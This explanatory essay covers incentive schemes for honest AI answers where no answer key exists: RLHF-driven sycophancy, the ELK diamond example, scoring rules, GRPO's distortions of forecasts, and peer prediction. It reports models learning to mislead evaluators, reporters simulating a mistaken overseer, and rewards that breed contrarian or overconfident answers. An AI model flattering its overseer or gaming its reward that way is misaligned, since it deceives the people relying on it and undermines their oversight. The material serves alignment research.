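# Rewarding AI systems for information their overseers did not already have

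## The problem: rewarding answers the overseer cannot check

Peer prediction, the Bayesian truth serum and the surprisingly popular rule are methods for getting honest and informative answers from people when nobody has an answer key. Economists and psychologists developed them for surveys, product ratings and crowdsourced work. All of them compare an answer with a baseline, a view that was available without that answer, and reward what the answer adds. Researchers now apply these methods to language models because the usual way of training them works poorly on questions that nobody can grade.

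The usual way to train a model to give better answers is reinforcement learning from a reward. The model produces answers, an overseer (the person or model that rewards or approves them) scores each one, and training shifts the model towards the kinds of answer that scored well. Whether an answer is true affects training only through the overseer's score. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) trains language models with peer prediction on the grounds that a model that is better than its overseer at a task can exploit the overseer's weak spots.

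### A reviewer who misses a flaw

Suppose a reviewer at a medical journal uses a language model to help check a paper. The paper reports a blood test that predicts a disease with high accuracy, and the reviewer judges the paper sound. But the model detects in the data files that several hundred patients appear twice under different identity numbers, once in the data used to build the test and once in the data used to evaluate it. The reported accuracy is therefore too high. Confirming this would take the reviewer days.

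The reviewer asks the model whether the paper has a serious flaw, then scores the reply 1 if they approve of it and 0 if they don't. "No serious flaw" gets a 1, while "Yes, the two patient groups overlap" gets a 0 because it looks wrong to the reviewer.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of training in which the size of the resulting shift is easy to compute. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward comes from people's comparisons of answers. In the idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training favours higher-reward answers, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the model initially reports the overlap 60% of the time, and β is 2. The weight on "no serious flaw" becomes 0.4 × e², about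 2.96, against 0.6 for the report. After training, the model says "no serious flaw" 83% of the time, although it has learned nothing new about the patients.

Shapira and colleagues show that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when, among the answers the model already gives, that behaviour correlates with a higher value of e^(βr). Whether approval teaches agreement therefore depends on whether the reward favours agreement, which varies. They took factual questions to which a user had attached a wrong belief, generated 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the error, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the rest.

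Researchers call this failure sycophancy, which means affirming what a user believes even when the facts are against it. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) reports that Perez and colleagues introduced the term in 2022 for a bias that comes from training on human approval, and that researchers have since used it loosely. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) limit the term to inappropriate agreement, since there is nothing wrong with agreeing with a correct claim. They also found that people's preference for agreement is weaker than usually assumed. In three datasets where people chose between answers, they chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Ties in agreeableness were the most common outcome, and the preference was often strongest where agreement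 was appropriate.

The reviewer doesn't want flattery and is grading in good faith, but will still favor wrong answers that match their own mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues call this self-agreement, where a rater who shares a misconception will prefer answers that repeat it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training on human feedback raised evaluators' approval by 9.4% on a question-answering task and 14.3% on programming, while correctness barely changed.

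### Two reporters with the same score

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, gave the problem its standard form in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine an AI that guards a diamond by operating machinery too complicated for people to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show. If a thief is going to tape a photograph of the diamond over the lens, the predictor has to represent the trick somehow to forecast the picture, so it contains the information that the diamond is gone. To get that information out, the developers add a second part, the reporter, which has access to the predictor's internal computation, and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

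They can train it only on cases where people know the answer, and two different kinds of reporter do well on those cases. The direct translator takes what the predictor represents and puts it into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. Wherever people judge correctly, the two give the same answers, so the reward can't favour one over the other. In the photograph case, however, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

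Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. If the people who label the training cases get even one wrong, as the medical reviewer did, the human simulator matches that label and the direct translator doesn't. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains that once one false answer is marked as right, the rule "tell the truth" no longer fits the data, while the rule "say what the questioner thinks is true" still does.

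To get better labels, Christiano and colleagues considered having the person who staged each theft label the result, since that person knows what really happened. They worry that the reporter could simulate this better-informed person instead, and would still fail on tricks that person couldn't imagine. Another idea is to penalise complexity, on the theory that reading off an existing conclusion takes less work than simulating a whole human mind. That seems plausible for many questions, but it fails if the predictor's concepts are far enough from ours, for instance if it tracks individual atoms and has no single item that stands for "the diamond".

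Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since turned the argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They distinguish truthfulness, which is saying what is true, from honesty, which is saying what one's own model of the world makes most probable. In one theorem, if evaluators make mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every agent that does the trained task optimally under all conditions will simulate the evaluator. The other theorem covers evaluators who are perfect in training but would err somewhere outside it. In that case, a training method that is indifferent between equally capable agents may produce one that simulates the evaluator. The theorem doesn't give a probability for this outcome, and it doesn't apply to a method that has some reason to prefer honest agents.

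Their evaluator scores answers against its own best guess. Peer prediction and related methods score answers against something else, which is much of their appeal. But the lemma behind the second theorem applies to any reward under which two different goals score equally well during training, so no such scheme can guarantee an honest model. At most, it can reward honest reporting in more of the cases where approval-based rewards penalize it.

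Other researchers keep the overseer but vary the quality of its oversight during training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) includes that quality in the model's input, in the hope that the model can then answer as it would for an ideal evaluator.

### Where a checker exists

This problem is less severe when something other than the overseer's opinion can settle the question. On November 6, 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008. The theorem implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the input than an ordinary computer needs. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof during the third day of the run. Lean,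 a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it.

Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, believed the proof before he understood it, because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had already gone through the argument (Aaronson 2026, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*). A reward based on Lean's check would have gone to this proof whether or not any overseer could follow it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the one they care about, but that takes far less work than finding the proof or checking it by hand.

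Unit tests similarly provide a way to check software. Forecasts can be checked once the event has happened, and proper scoring rules use the outcome to give forecasters the highest expected score for stating their true beliefs. A verdict on a medical paper has no equivalent check. Somebody could rerun the study, but not for every answer in a training run.

People can check such verdicts a few at a time. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in AI papers that had passed peer review, with a second pass to remove false alarms. They then examined 316 of the alleged mistakes by hand, confirming 263, including errors in proofs and formulas, and rejecting 53. So in this kind of work a model can quite often be right when it disagrees with its overseers, but experts had to check every item to find out when it was.

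### Three baselines and two outcomes

If approval is the wrong thing to reward and no checker is available, one could instead reward what an answer adds to some baseline. The reviewer's case has three possible baselines.

The crowd is the view of a group of respondents, say five reviewers of whom four call the paper sound. The ensemble is the combined output of several models. The overseer's own prior view is the third: if the reviewer put a 10% chance on a serious flaw before asking, an answer counts by how far it improves on that figure. (A variant puts a second AI system in the reviewer's place and pays for how useful the answer is to it.)

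The choice of baseline matters because different baselines miss different things. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. If the baseline were all the systems together, a new model would be rewarded for catching a planted error only if it was one of those seven.

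Human crowds and ensembles of models also differ in how independent their members are. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 separate criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their points, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. Agreement among five models is therefore probably weaker evidence than agreement among five people, since the models may share an error. Yet about a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms had no counterpart in any human review, and a reward measured against a human baseline would be meant to encourage contributions of this sort.

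Such a reward might bring out hidden knowledge, which a model can be shown to have but does not report by default. For example, *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3 models, which their Chinese developer trained to censor certain political topics, often state falsehoods about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden knowledge of ordinary trivia in three small open models. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal states and tested whether it ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the model's own output probabilities did. The classifier did better for all three models, by 40% on average, though the gap ranged from 14% for one model to 57% for another.

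Some gaps of this kind arise because the model's threshold for saying "yes" is in the wrong place. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a small model that answered "yes" to every question and so scored 50%, although its output probabilities still separated true from false. The information was available from those probabilities without examining the model's internals.

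The other possible outcome is manufactured contrarianism, in which a model disagrees with the baseline without better information because disagreement is rewarded. Suppose the journal rewards every alleged flaw that the reviewer had not thought of and cannot refute. The model that noticed the duplicated patients is rewarded, but so is a model that invents an obscure statistical objection, which is easier. Rewarding every disagreement with peer review would have given each of the 53 false alarms in Bianchi and colleagues' study the same reward as each of the 263 real mistakes. Kim and colleagues list an overly critical stance on minor issues among the habits that AI reviewers have and human reviewers do not, so the tendency exists before anyone rewards it. Litvak did not count false alarms, so it is unclear how many accompanied the 93 errors.

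### Signals, equilibria and information

The schemes that try to pay for the first outcome without buying the second share a small vocabulary.

A **private signal** is what one respondent knows or believes about a question but others cannot see directly. What the model knows about the duplicated patients is its private signal. Qiu and colleagues treat each model's honest answer as its signal.

A **prior** is a probability before seeing a signal, and a **posterior** is the probability after. Suppose 10% of papers like this one have a serious flaw, and duplicated records turn up in 80% of flawed papers and 5% of sound ones. The prior probability of a serious flaw is 10%. After the model finds duplicates, the posterior is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), or 64%.

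A **truthful equilibrium** is a situation in which nobody gains by lying as long as everyone else is truthful. Suppose two reviewers each get a dollar if their verdicts match. Honesty is an equilibrium if a reviewer who spots a flaw thinks there is a 70% chance that the other spotted it too, and a reviewer who spots nothing thinks the other probably spotted nothing either. But always saying "no flaw" is also an equilibrium, and it earns both reviewers the dollar every time. Paying for agreement also fails on flaws that most reviewers miss, because a reviewer who sees a flaw that only 30% catch does better by saying "no flaw".

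**Mutual information** measures how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and is zero when the two are independent. Suppose two models each flag half of all papers. If the second decides by coin toss, its verdicts carry no information about the first's. If the two agree on 90% of papers, learning one verdict removes about 0.53 of the one bit of uncertainty in the other. Mutual information does not depend on why the models agree, so two models that share an error also have high mutual information. So do two models that always contradict each other.

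Many of the training experiments use **group relative policy optimization** (GRPO) to update a model based on rewards. The model produces a group of answers to the same question, and a formula, a person or another model scores each one. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's mean more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

In the reviewer's case, suppose five of eight answers are "no serious flaw" and receive a reward of 1 each, while the other three report the overlap and receive 0. The three correct reports fall below the mean reward of 0.625, so training makes such reports less likely. Bhattacharjee and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they trained a small Llama model with GRPO against an AI judge. They picked out values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that were likely to make a judge favour agreement. Scoring rubrics that emphasised those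 values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rubrics that played them down.

GRPO also can only reinforce answers the model produces. On 9% of Gekhman and colleagues' questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, but the model never gave that answer in 1,000 attempts. Changing the reward would not help on those questions, because the group of sampled answers would contain no correct answer to reward.

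## Paying for improvement on a baseline when the truth is later known

Rewarding what an answer adds to a baseline is easiest when the truth eventually comes out, as it does for forecasts. The overseer records the forecast, waits for the event, and pays according to a formula. (The same formulas work for a random sample of answers that the overseer audits.)

### The log score and the gain over a baseline

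A forecaster gives each possible outcome x a probability q(x). After the event, the log score is ln q(x), the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. A probability of 70% scores −0.357, 100% scores 0, and 0% scores negative infinity. The log score is a strictly proper scoring rule, which *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2020) defines as a rule that gives a forecaster's true belief a strictly higher expected score than any other report.

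The Brier score is also strictly proper. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the stated probability of yes and the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

To pay for improvement on a baseline, the overseer subtracts the baseline's own log score. If the baseline gave outcome x the probability b(x), the forecaster's gain is ln q(x) − ln b(x). A forecaster whose true belief is p expects a gain of

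Σ p(x) ln [q(x) / b(x)] = D(p‖b) − D(p‖q).

Here D(p‖b) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / b(x)] is the relative entropy between p and b. It is zero when they are the same and positive otherwise. The forecaster controls only q, which appears only in D(p‖q), so the best report is q = p. The expected gain is then D(p‖b), the relative entropy between belief and baseline, which is zero if the forecaster agrees with the baseline.

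Suppose a crowd puts 60% on an event and a model believes 70%. Reporting 70% has an expected gain of 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4), or about 0.022 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Repeating the crowd's 60% gains 0. Exaggerating to 90% has an expected gain of 0.7 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.3 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about −0.132 nats, an expected loss about six times as large as the expected gain from honesty.

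The expected reward for an honest report is much larger when it disagrees more with the baseline. In the medical example, the duplicated patients raised the probability of a serious flaw from 10% to 64%. If someone later established whether the paper was flawed, reporting 64% against the reviewer's 10% would have an expected gain of about 0.86 nats, roughly forty times the gain in the crowd example.

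All of these figures assume that the model's belief is right. If the crowd is right instead, and such events happen 60% of the time, a model that sincerely reports 70% loses about 0.023 nats per question on average. The rule therefore penalizes even sincere disagreement when the model has no better information than the crowd.

The argument also holds only if the forecaster can't influence the baseline. A model that advised the crowd beforehand could increase its later gain by misleading the crowd.

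### Paying only for positive gains

Paying for improvements without charging for mistakes ruins the incentive. A journal would do this if it paid for flaws that turn out to be real and ignored false alarms, much as software companies pay bug bounties. Suppose the baseline and the forecaster both consider an event 90% likely, and the overseer pays the forecaster's gain over the baseline when it is positive and nothing otherwise.

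| Report | Payment if the event happens (90%) | Payment if it doesn't (10%) | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (honest) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.105 | 0 | 0.095 |
| 0% | 0 | 2.303 | 0.230 |

The forecaster does best by declaring an event impossible while believing it 90% likely. If losses counted, reporting either 0% or 100% would risk an infinite penalty. Contradicting the baseline earns more than exaggerating it because the baseline gave the unlikely outcome so little probability, leaving more room for improvement there. The same is true for any baseline above 50%. The payment rule makes the forecaster contrarian without any dislike of the crowd or error of judgment.

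Training code often limits losses more mildly, since an infinite penalty is unusable. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) treat any probability below 0.1% as 0.1%, so the worst valid log score is about −6.9. This punishes overconfidence about unlikely events a little less than the pure rule would, but doesn't change the incentives for nearly all forecasts.

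### Hanson's market scoring rule

In *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003), the economist Robin Hanson proposed a market that pays traders for improving on a baseline. The market displays a current probability as its price, and anyone can replace it with their own. Once the outcome is known, each trader receives the log score of their probability minus the log score of the one they replaced, which is their baseline.

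Suppose the sponsor opens at 50%, Ana moves the price to 60%, Ben moves it to 70% and Chloe moves it to 40%. If the event happens, Ana receives ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.182, Ben receives 0.154, and Chloe pays 0.560. The intermediate prices cancel out, so the traders' payoffs sum to ln(0.4/0.5), or −0.223, and the sponsor gains 0.223. With an opening price of 50%, the sponsor can never lose more than ln 2, about 0.69, however many people trade.

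*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) explains that an informed trader in such a market can secure a profit by moving the price exactly to their own forecast, and that the expected profit equals how much more accurate their forecast is than the old price. This applies to a trader who trades only once. Someone who plans to trade again can influence the baseline for their later trade. They could push the price the wrong way, let others build on the error, and then collect for correcting it. Hanson's rule also needs a known outcome to determine payments, unlike self-resolving markets, which are a form of peer prediction.

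The largest prediction markets today, Kalshi and Polymarket, match buyers with sellers instead of using Hanson's rule. Traders there buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. But profit on these markets is only loosely tied to accuracy. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, the price is 50%, the true probability is 60%, and a forecaster says 90%. The forecast is further from the truth than the price, but the forecaster still makes money on average by buying, because the event is more likely than the price implies.

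Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) found something similar in a simulation in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. Their best model had a Brier score of 0.190 on 1,265 Polymarket questions, clearly worse than the market's 0.151, yet betting one share on every question according to its forecasts would have earned $52. Trading profit is therefore a poor substitute for a score when the aim is an honest probability. Gu and colleagues also show that common betting rules can lose money with forecasts that are better than the price, and they derive the bet sizes that avoid this. For the log score, the trader's position in each outcome is the log of their probability minus the log of the price.

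A market price is a demanding baseline partly because different traders make different mistakes, but language models tend to make the same ones. In the markets studied in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten model traders provided only about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters, and adding more didn't help. Much of the overlap came from training on people's preferences between answers. In the Tulu 3 family of open models, this training raised the correlation between forecasters by 0.24 at the smaller model size and 0.28 at the larger. Beating a price set by such traders would be less impressive than beating Polymarket's.

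### Contests with one winner

Many forecasting competitions score entries with a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest forecasts, but then give the prize only to the top scorer, which undoes that incentive. Suppose ten contestants all believe an event is 70% likely, and nine of them say so. If the tenth also says 70%, everyone ties and has a 10% chance of the prize. If the tenth says 71%, they win outright whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. Even saying 69% is better than saying 70%, because it wins whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 30% of the time.

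Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, study forecasters who each have a private signal about a number, such as next year's growth rate, along with a prior estimate that everybody shares. An honest forecast is a weighted average of the two. In a winner-take-all contest, many rivals end up near the shared estimate, so anyone who wins there splits the prize with more people. Forecasters therefore give their private signals too much weight, and their forecasts spread too far apart. If forecasters instead want a reputation for being well informed, and their audience takes forecasts at face value, they move their forecasts towards the shared estimate.

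*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) considers forecasters who receive a proper score but also care about beating a rival. They typically do best to report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe, so their forecasts look overconfident even if their beliefs are accurate. This will mislead readers who take the numbers literally, though a reader who knows how the forecasters exaggerate can correct for it.

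*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) uses lotteries to restore the incentive to report honestly. Each event awards one point to one of the n contestants by lottery. A contestant's chance of winning the point is 1/n, plus 1/n times the difference between their proper score, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the average score of the others. Because this chance rises linearly with the contestant's proper score, honest reporting maximizes their expected chance of winning the point. The contestant with the most points wins the prize, and if the events are independent, honesty is still the best strategy for the contest as a whole.

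Suppose ten contestants are scored with a scaled Brier score, and nine honestly report 70%. If the tenth also believes 70% and reports it, they have a 10% chance of winning the point. Claiming certainty raises that chance to 10.9% if the event happens but lowers it to 4.9% if it doesn't, for an average of 9.1%. Because luck helps decide who wins each point, the organizer needs many events before the most accurate forecaster is likely to come first.

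### When training turns a score into a contest

Under GRPO, rewarding a model for its gain over a fixed market price trains it exactly as rewarding the plain score would, because GRPO compares each answer with its group's mean. The price has the same score whichever answer it is compared with, so subtracting that score shifts every reward in the group, and their mean, by the same amount. If a model forecasts 70% and 90% for an event that happens, the log scores are −0.357 and −0.105, and each is 0.126 from their mean. Against a market price of 60%, the gains are 0.154 and 0.405, again 0.126 from their mean. The baseline matters only if the overseer changes the formula, for instance by ignoring losses.

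Standard GRPO also divides each reward's distance from the mean by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which does change the incentive. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers per question, this keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards, so the size of the difference no longer matters.

In the earlier example of 70% and 90% forecasts, suppose the event's true probability is 70%. The 90% forecast then scores 0.25 higher than the 70% forecast when the event happens and 1.10 lower when it doesn't, so the honest forecast is ahead by 0.15 on average. But after the division, a win and a loss have the same size, and training favours the 90% forecast because it wins 70% of the time. The division has turned a proper scoring rule into a contest with one winner, with the same result as in Lichtendahl and Winkler's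 model.

Larger groups retain some information about margins, but a bias remains. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that the division gives each outcome less weight the more the scores under that outcome vary. Once a model's forecasts are mostly above 50%, their scores vary more when the event does not happen than when it does. The division then shrinks the penalties for overconfidence more than the rewards for it, which pushes the forecasts higher and worsens the imbalance.

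They tested this first on artificial questions with known probabilities. Standard GRPO pushed forecasts to the highest available number when the true probability was above 50% and to the lowest when it was below. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to predict whether switching off a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. Calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. Accuracy in picking the likelier outcome was nearly the same (67% and 68%), so an overseer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

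The same thing happens with forecasts of world events. In Turtel and colleagues' 2025 experiments on Polymarket questions, 39.3% of forecasts from a model trained with standard GRPO were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% when they dropped the division. One answer ended "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1". But without the division, the model sometimes produced gibberish or switched between English and Chinese, so they added penalties to the reward to limit this.

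*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to questions with more than two outcomes, where the division can sharpen forecasts, flatten them or move probability from one outcome to another. In the paper's runs with GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, the division made forecasts too sharp under both the Brier and the log score. Several recent forecasting projects avoid this distortion by subtracting the mean and leaving out the division.

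### What forecasting rewards have taught models

With that correction, training on outcomes works fairly well. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (March 2026) describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 questions with a Brier reward. Mantic tested the model by its gain in log score over a baseline of always saying 50%, scaled so that perfect foresight scores 100. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above that of Gemini 3 Pro, one of the strongest models in the comparison.

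The trained model also made different forecasts from the others. The best combination of five forecasts that Mantic found contained two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The reward gave no credit for being different. The model helped the group because it was accurate in its own way, which is what a reward for added information is supposed to achieve. But the research notes supplied with each question mattered a great deal. Without them and Mantic's tools for building a forecast, training added only 3 points instead of 7.

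Ye and colleagues tested whether such training draws out what a model could already have inferred or teaches it to find new evidence. They trained GLM-4.5-Air to search news archives and forecast the same event on several dates, then swapped the articles that the trained and untrained versions had collected. The trained version's Brier score was better by about 0.06 when both versions read the same articles. A given version's score improved by only 0.011 to 0.016 when it read the trained version's articles instead of the untrained version's. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning available evidence into better probabilities.

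Some of that was a general correction of the model's confidence, because the trained version was also better by 0.035 without any articles. But its advantage was larger when it had articles to read, so it was probably also using the evidence better. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that training an 8-billion-parameter model to forecast, using questions made from daily news, also reduced its false statements on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, so the benefit may extend beyond forecasting.

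The choice of proper rule makes some difference in practice, even though all proper rules have the same best answer in theory. Turtel and colleagues (2026) trained gpt-oss-120b with five rules. Calibration error fell from 0.110 before training to 0.043 with the log score and 0.057 with the Brier score, but only to 0.095 with a rule that puts most of its weight on forecasts near 50%. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so the smaller differences may be noise. Mantic preferred the Brier score because training with it was more stable, which may be due to its bounded penalties.

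### Whether models copy the crowd

Some developers reward a model for matching the market price instead of the outcome. A price is available immediately and is less noisy than a single yes or no. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, did this with small Qwen models and 512 Polymarket questions. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, came closer to market prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024. Levy's earlier attempts to train on outcomes had produced models that predicted 50% for every question, which Levy attributed to noise. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets keeping GRPO's division by the standard deviation and thinks this weakened the outcome-based results.

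Rewarding a model for matching the market price rewards agreement, so it has the same defect as rewarding approval. If the price is 60% and the model has good evidence for 70%, reporting 70% lowers its reward by about 0.023 nats compared with repeating the price. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a model trained only on market predictions will struggle to surpass the market, and recommends also basing rewards on outcomes.

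A model can also copy the crowd because it sees the price while forecasting. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) gave six models a tool for looking up the price, and all six models' forecasts converged on it. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.186 to 0.215, against 0.189 for the crowd, and none reliably beat the crowd. A forecaster without better information should adopt a good baseline, and a proper score rewards it for doing so, so this copying is not dishonest. But copying makes it hard to tell what information the model has, so Afifi and colleagues hid the price during training and in their main tests.

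Without the price, their trained 35-billion-parameter model scored 0.254 (lower is better), just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256. Both did slightly worse than always answering 50%, which would have scored 0.250. They had deliberately chosen uncertain questions, with market prices between 10% and 90%. Training reduced calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128, but seeing the price helped more than training did. Hiding it worsened scores by 0.04 to 0.075, depending on the model.

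Other systems have improved on the market price. On one set of market questions in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), where lower scores are better, the price alone scored 0.096. The best earlier language model scored 0.109 even though it saw the price, while the AIA Forecaster, which also had access to the price, scored 0.075. In a Metaculus tournament in the fall of 2025, Mantic's system, which at the time used models without forecasting training, beat the participants' combined forecast.

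Ye and colleagues measure a model's improvement on the crowd's forecasts by its gain in log score, though they use this to evaluate models and not as a reward. Before training, GLM-4.5-Air trailed the crowd by 0.726 nats per forecast, about as much as a forecast that divides the probability evenly among the outcomes. Training reduced the deficit to 0.399. The best model they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from February 2026, trailed by 0.364.

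Even a real advantage over the crowd takes many questions to detect. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (*Foresight Arena*, 2026) propose ranking AI forecasters by how much their Brier scores improve on the market price, so that repeating the price earns zero. They calculate that detecting an average improvement of 0.02 with 80% reliability takes about 350 resolved questions. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities would have that advantage if the price were typically off by 14 percentage points. If the price were off by 10 points, as in the example of a 60% crowd and a 70% model, the improvement would be 0.01 and the test would need about 1,400 questions.

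## Peer prediction: scoring an answer by what it says about other answers

When no outcome will ever settle a question, peer prediction scores an answer using another respondent's answer. The overseer turns each answer into a forecast of what a peer will say about the same question, then scores that forecast against the peer's actual answer.

### Turning a report into a forecast

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) set out the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, with product ratings, grant panels and academic reviewing in mind. In their worked example, half of all products are good and half are bad. A good product pleases 85% of its buyers, a bad one pleases 45%, and everyone involved knows these figures. Payment takes three steps:

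1. A buyer reports being pleased or displeased.
2. The overseer uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely another buyer of the same product, the peer, is to be pleased. The answer is 71% after a report of "pleased" and 54% after "displeased".
3. The peer reports, and the overseer pays the first buyer the log score of that forecast. A buyer who said "displeased" gets ln 0.54 if the peer is pleased and ln 0.46 if not.

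A disappointed buyer still thinks the peer was probably pleased, because 65% of all buyers are. If the overseer simply paid a dollar for matching reports, anyone who expected to be in the minority would earn more by lying. This buyer would average 54 cents by claiming to be pleased and 46 cents by telling the truth.

Under peer prediction, telling the truth has an expected score of −0.69 and lying has one of −0.75. The lie would match the peer more often, but it also makes the overseer forecast 71%, which this buyer thinks is too high. The log score is proper, so respondents expect the highest score when the overseer's forecast equals their own belief about the peer, and an honest report produces that forecast.

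Rewarding agreement can still work for things that everybody notices. Waggoner and Chen (2013), in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, note that simple schemes such as the ESP Game have had great success in practice. In that game, two strangers see the same picture and score when they type the same label. Anyone who sees a dog expects the other player to see one too. But a player who recognises a rare breed does better to type "dog", because the other player may not know the breed.

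The overseer can multiply the scores or add a constant without changing which report is best, and can use this to pay for effort. If everyone else is honest, a buyer who says "pleased" without trying the product expects a score of −0.66, against −0.63 for trying it and reporting honestly. Because this difference is small, the overseer has to pay about $42 per point to make trying the product worthwhile if it takes a dollar's worth of effort.

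The method requires the overseer to know how reports relate to one another, which Miller and colleagues suggest estimating from past ratings. A harder requirement is that respondents know nothing about the peer's answer beyond what they report. Miller and colleagues give the example of an economist on a grant panel who also has some idea of what the computer scientists will think of a proposal. If the overseer asks only for the economist's own opinion, the economist may gain by shading it towards what a computer scientist would say. They compare this to a "yes man" who tells the boss what the boss already thinks, and the human simulator described earlier is an extreme case. They note that no scoring function can recover the respondent's own view alone in this situation, and they advise asking for each kind of information separately.

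### When everyone gives the same answer

As with payment for agreement, a constant answer is an equilibrium here. If every buyer always reports "pleased", each scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, well above the −0.63 that honest buyers average. A buyer who reports "displeased" while the others report "pleased" scores only −0.62, so no buyer gains by deviating alone. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium, because the overseer learns nothing about the products. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, confirm that honesty is typically not the highest-scoring equilibrium of the original method.

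Miller and colleagues proposed two defences against collusion. The overseer can fund each respondent's payment from another respondent's, so that payments sum to zero and the group as a whole can't gain. The overseer can also choose the peers at random after all the reports are in, so that colluders don't know whom to match. The first defence removes the group's profit from always saying "pleased", but it doesn't make honesty more profitable for the group.

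### Paying for mutual information

*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proposes a more general approach, which is to pay each respondent an amount equal to the mutual information between their reports and a peer's.

Suppose two reviewers judge whether papers have a serious flaw. Half of the papers do, and each reviewer's private signal is right 80% of the time, independently of the other's. Honest reviewers agree when both are right (64%) or both are wrong (4%), so 68% of the time. Before seeing the first reviewer's verdict, the overseer gives each possible verdict from the second a 50% chance. Afterwards, the overseer gives a matching verdict 68%. Paying the gain in log score over that 50% baseline comes to ln(0.68/0.5), or 0.307, for a match and ln(0.32/0.5), or −0.446, for a mismatch.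 The average is

0.68 × 0.307 − 0.32 × 0.446 ≈ 0.066 nats.

This is the mutual information between the two sets of verdicts. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that, in general, the expected gain in log score from seeing one more signal equals the mutual information between that signal and the thing being forecast.

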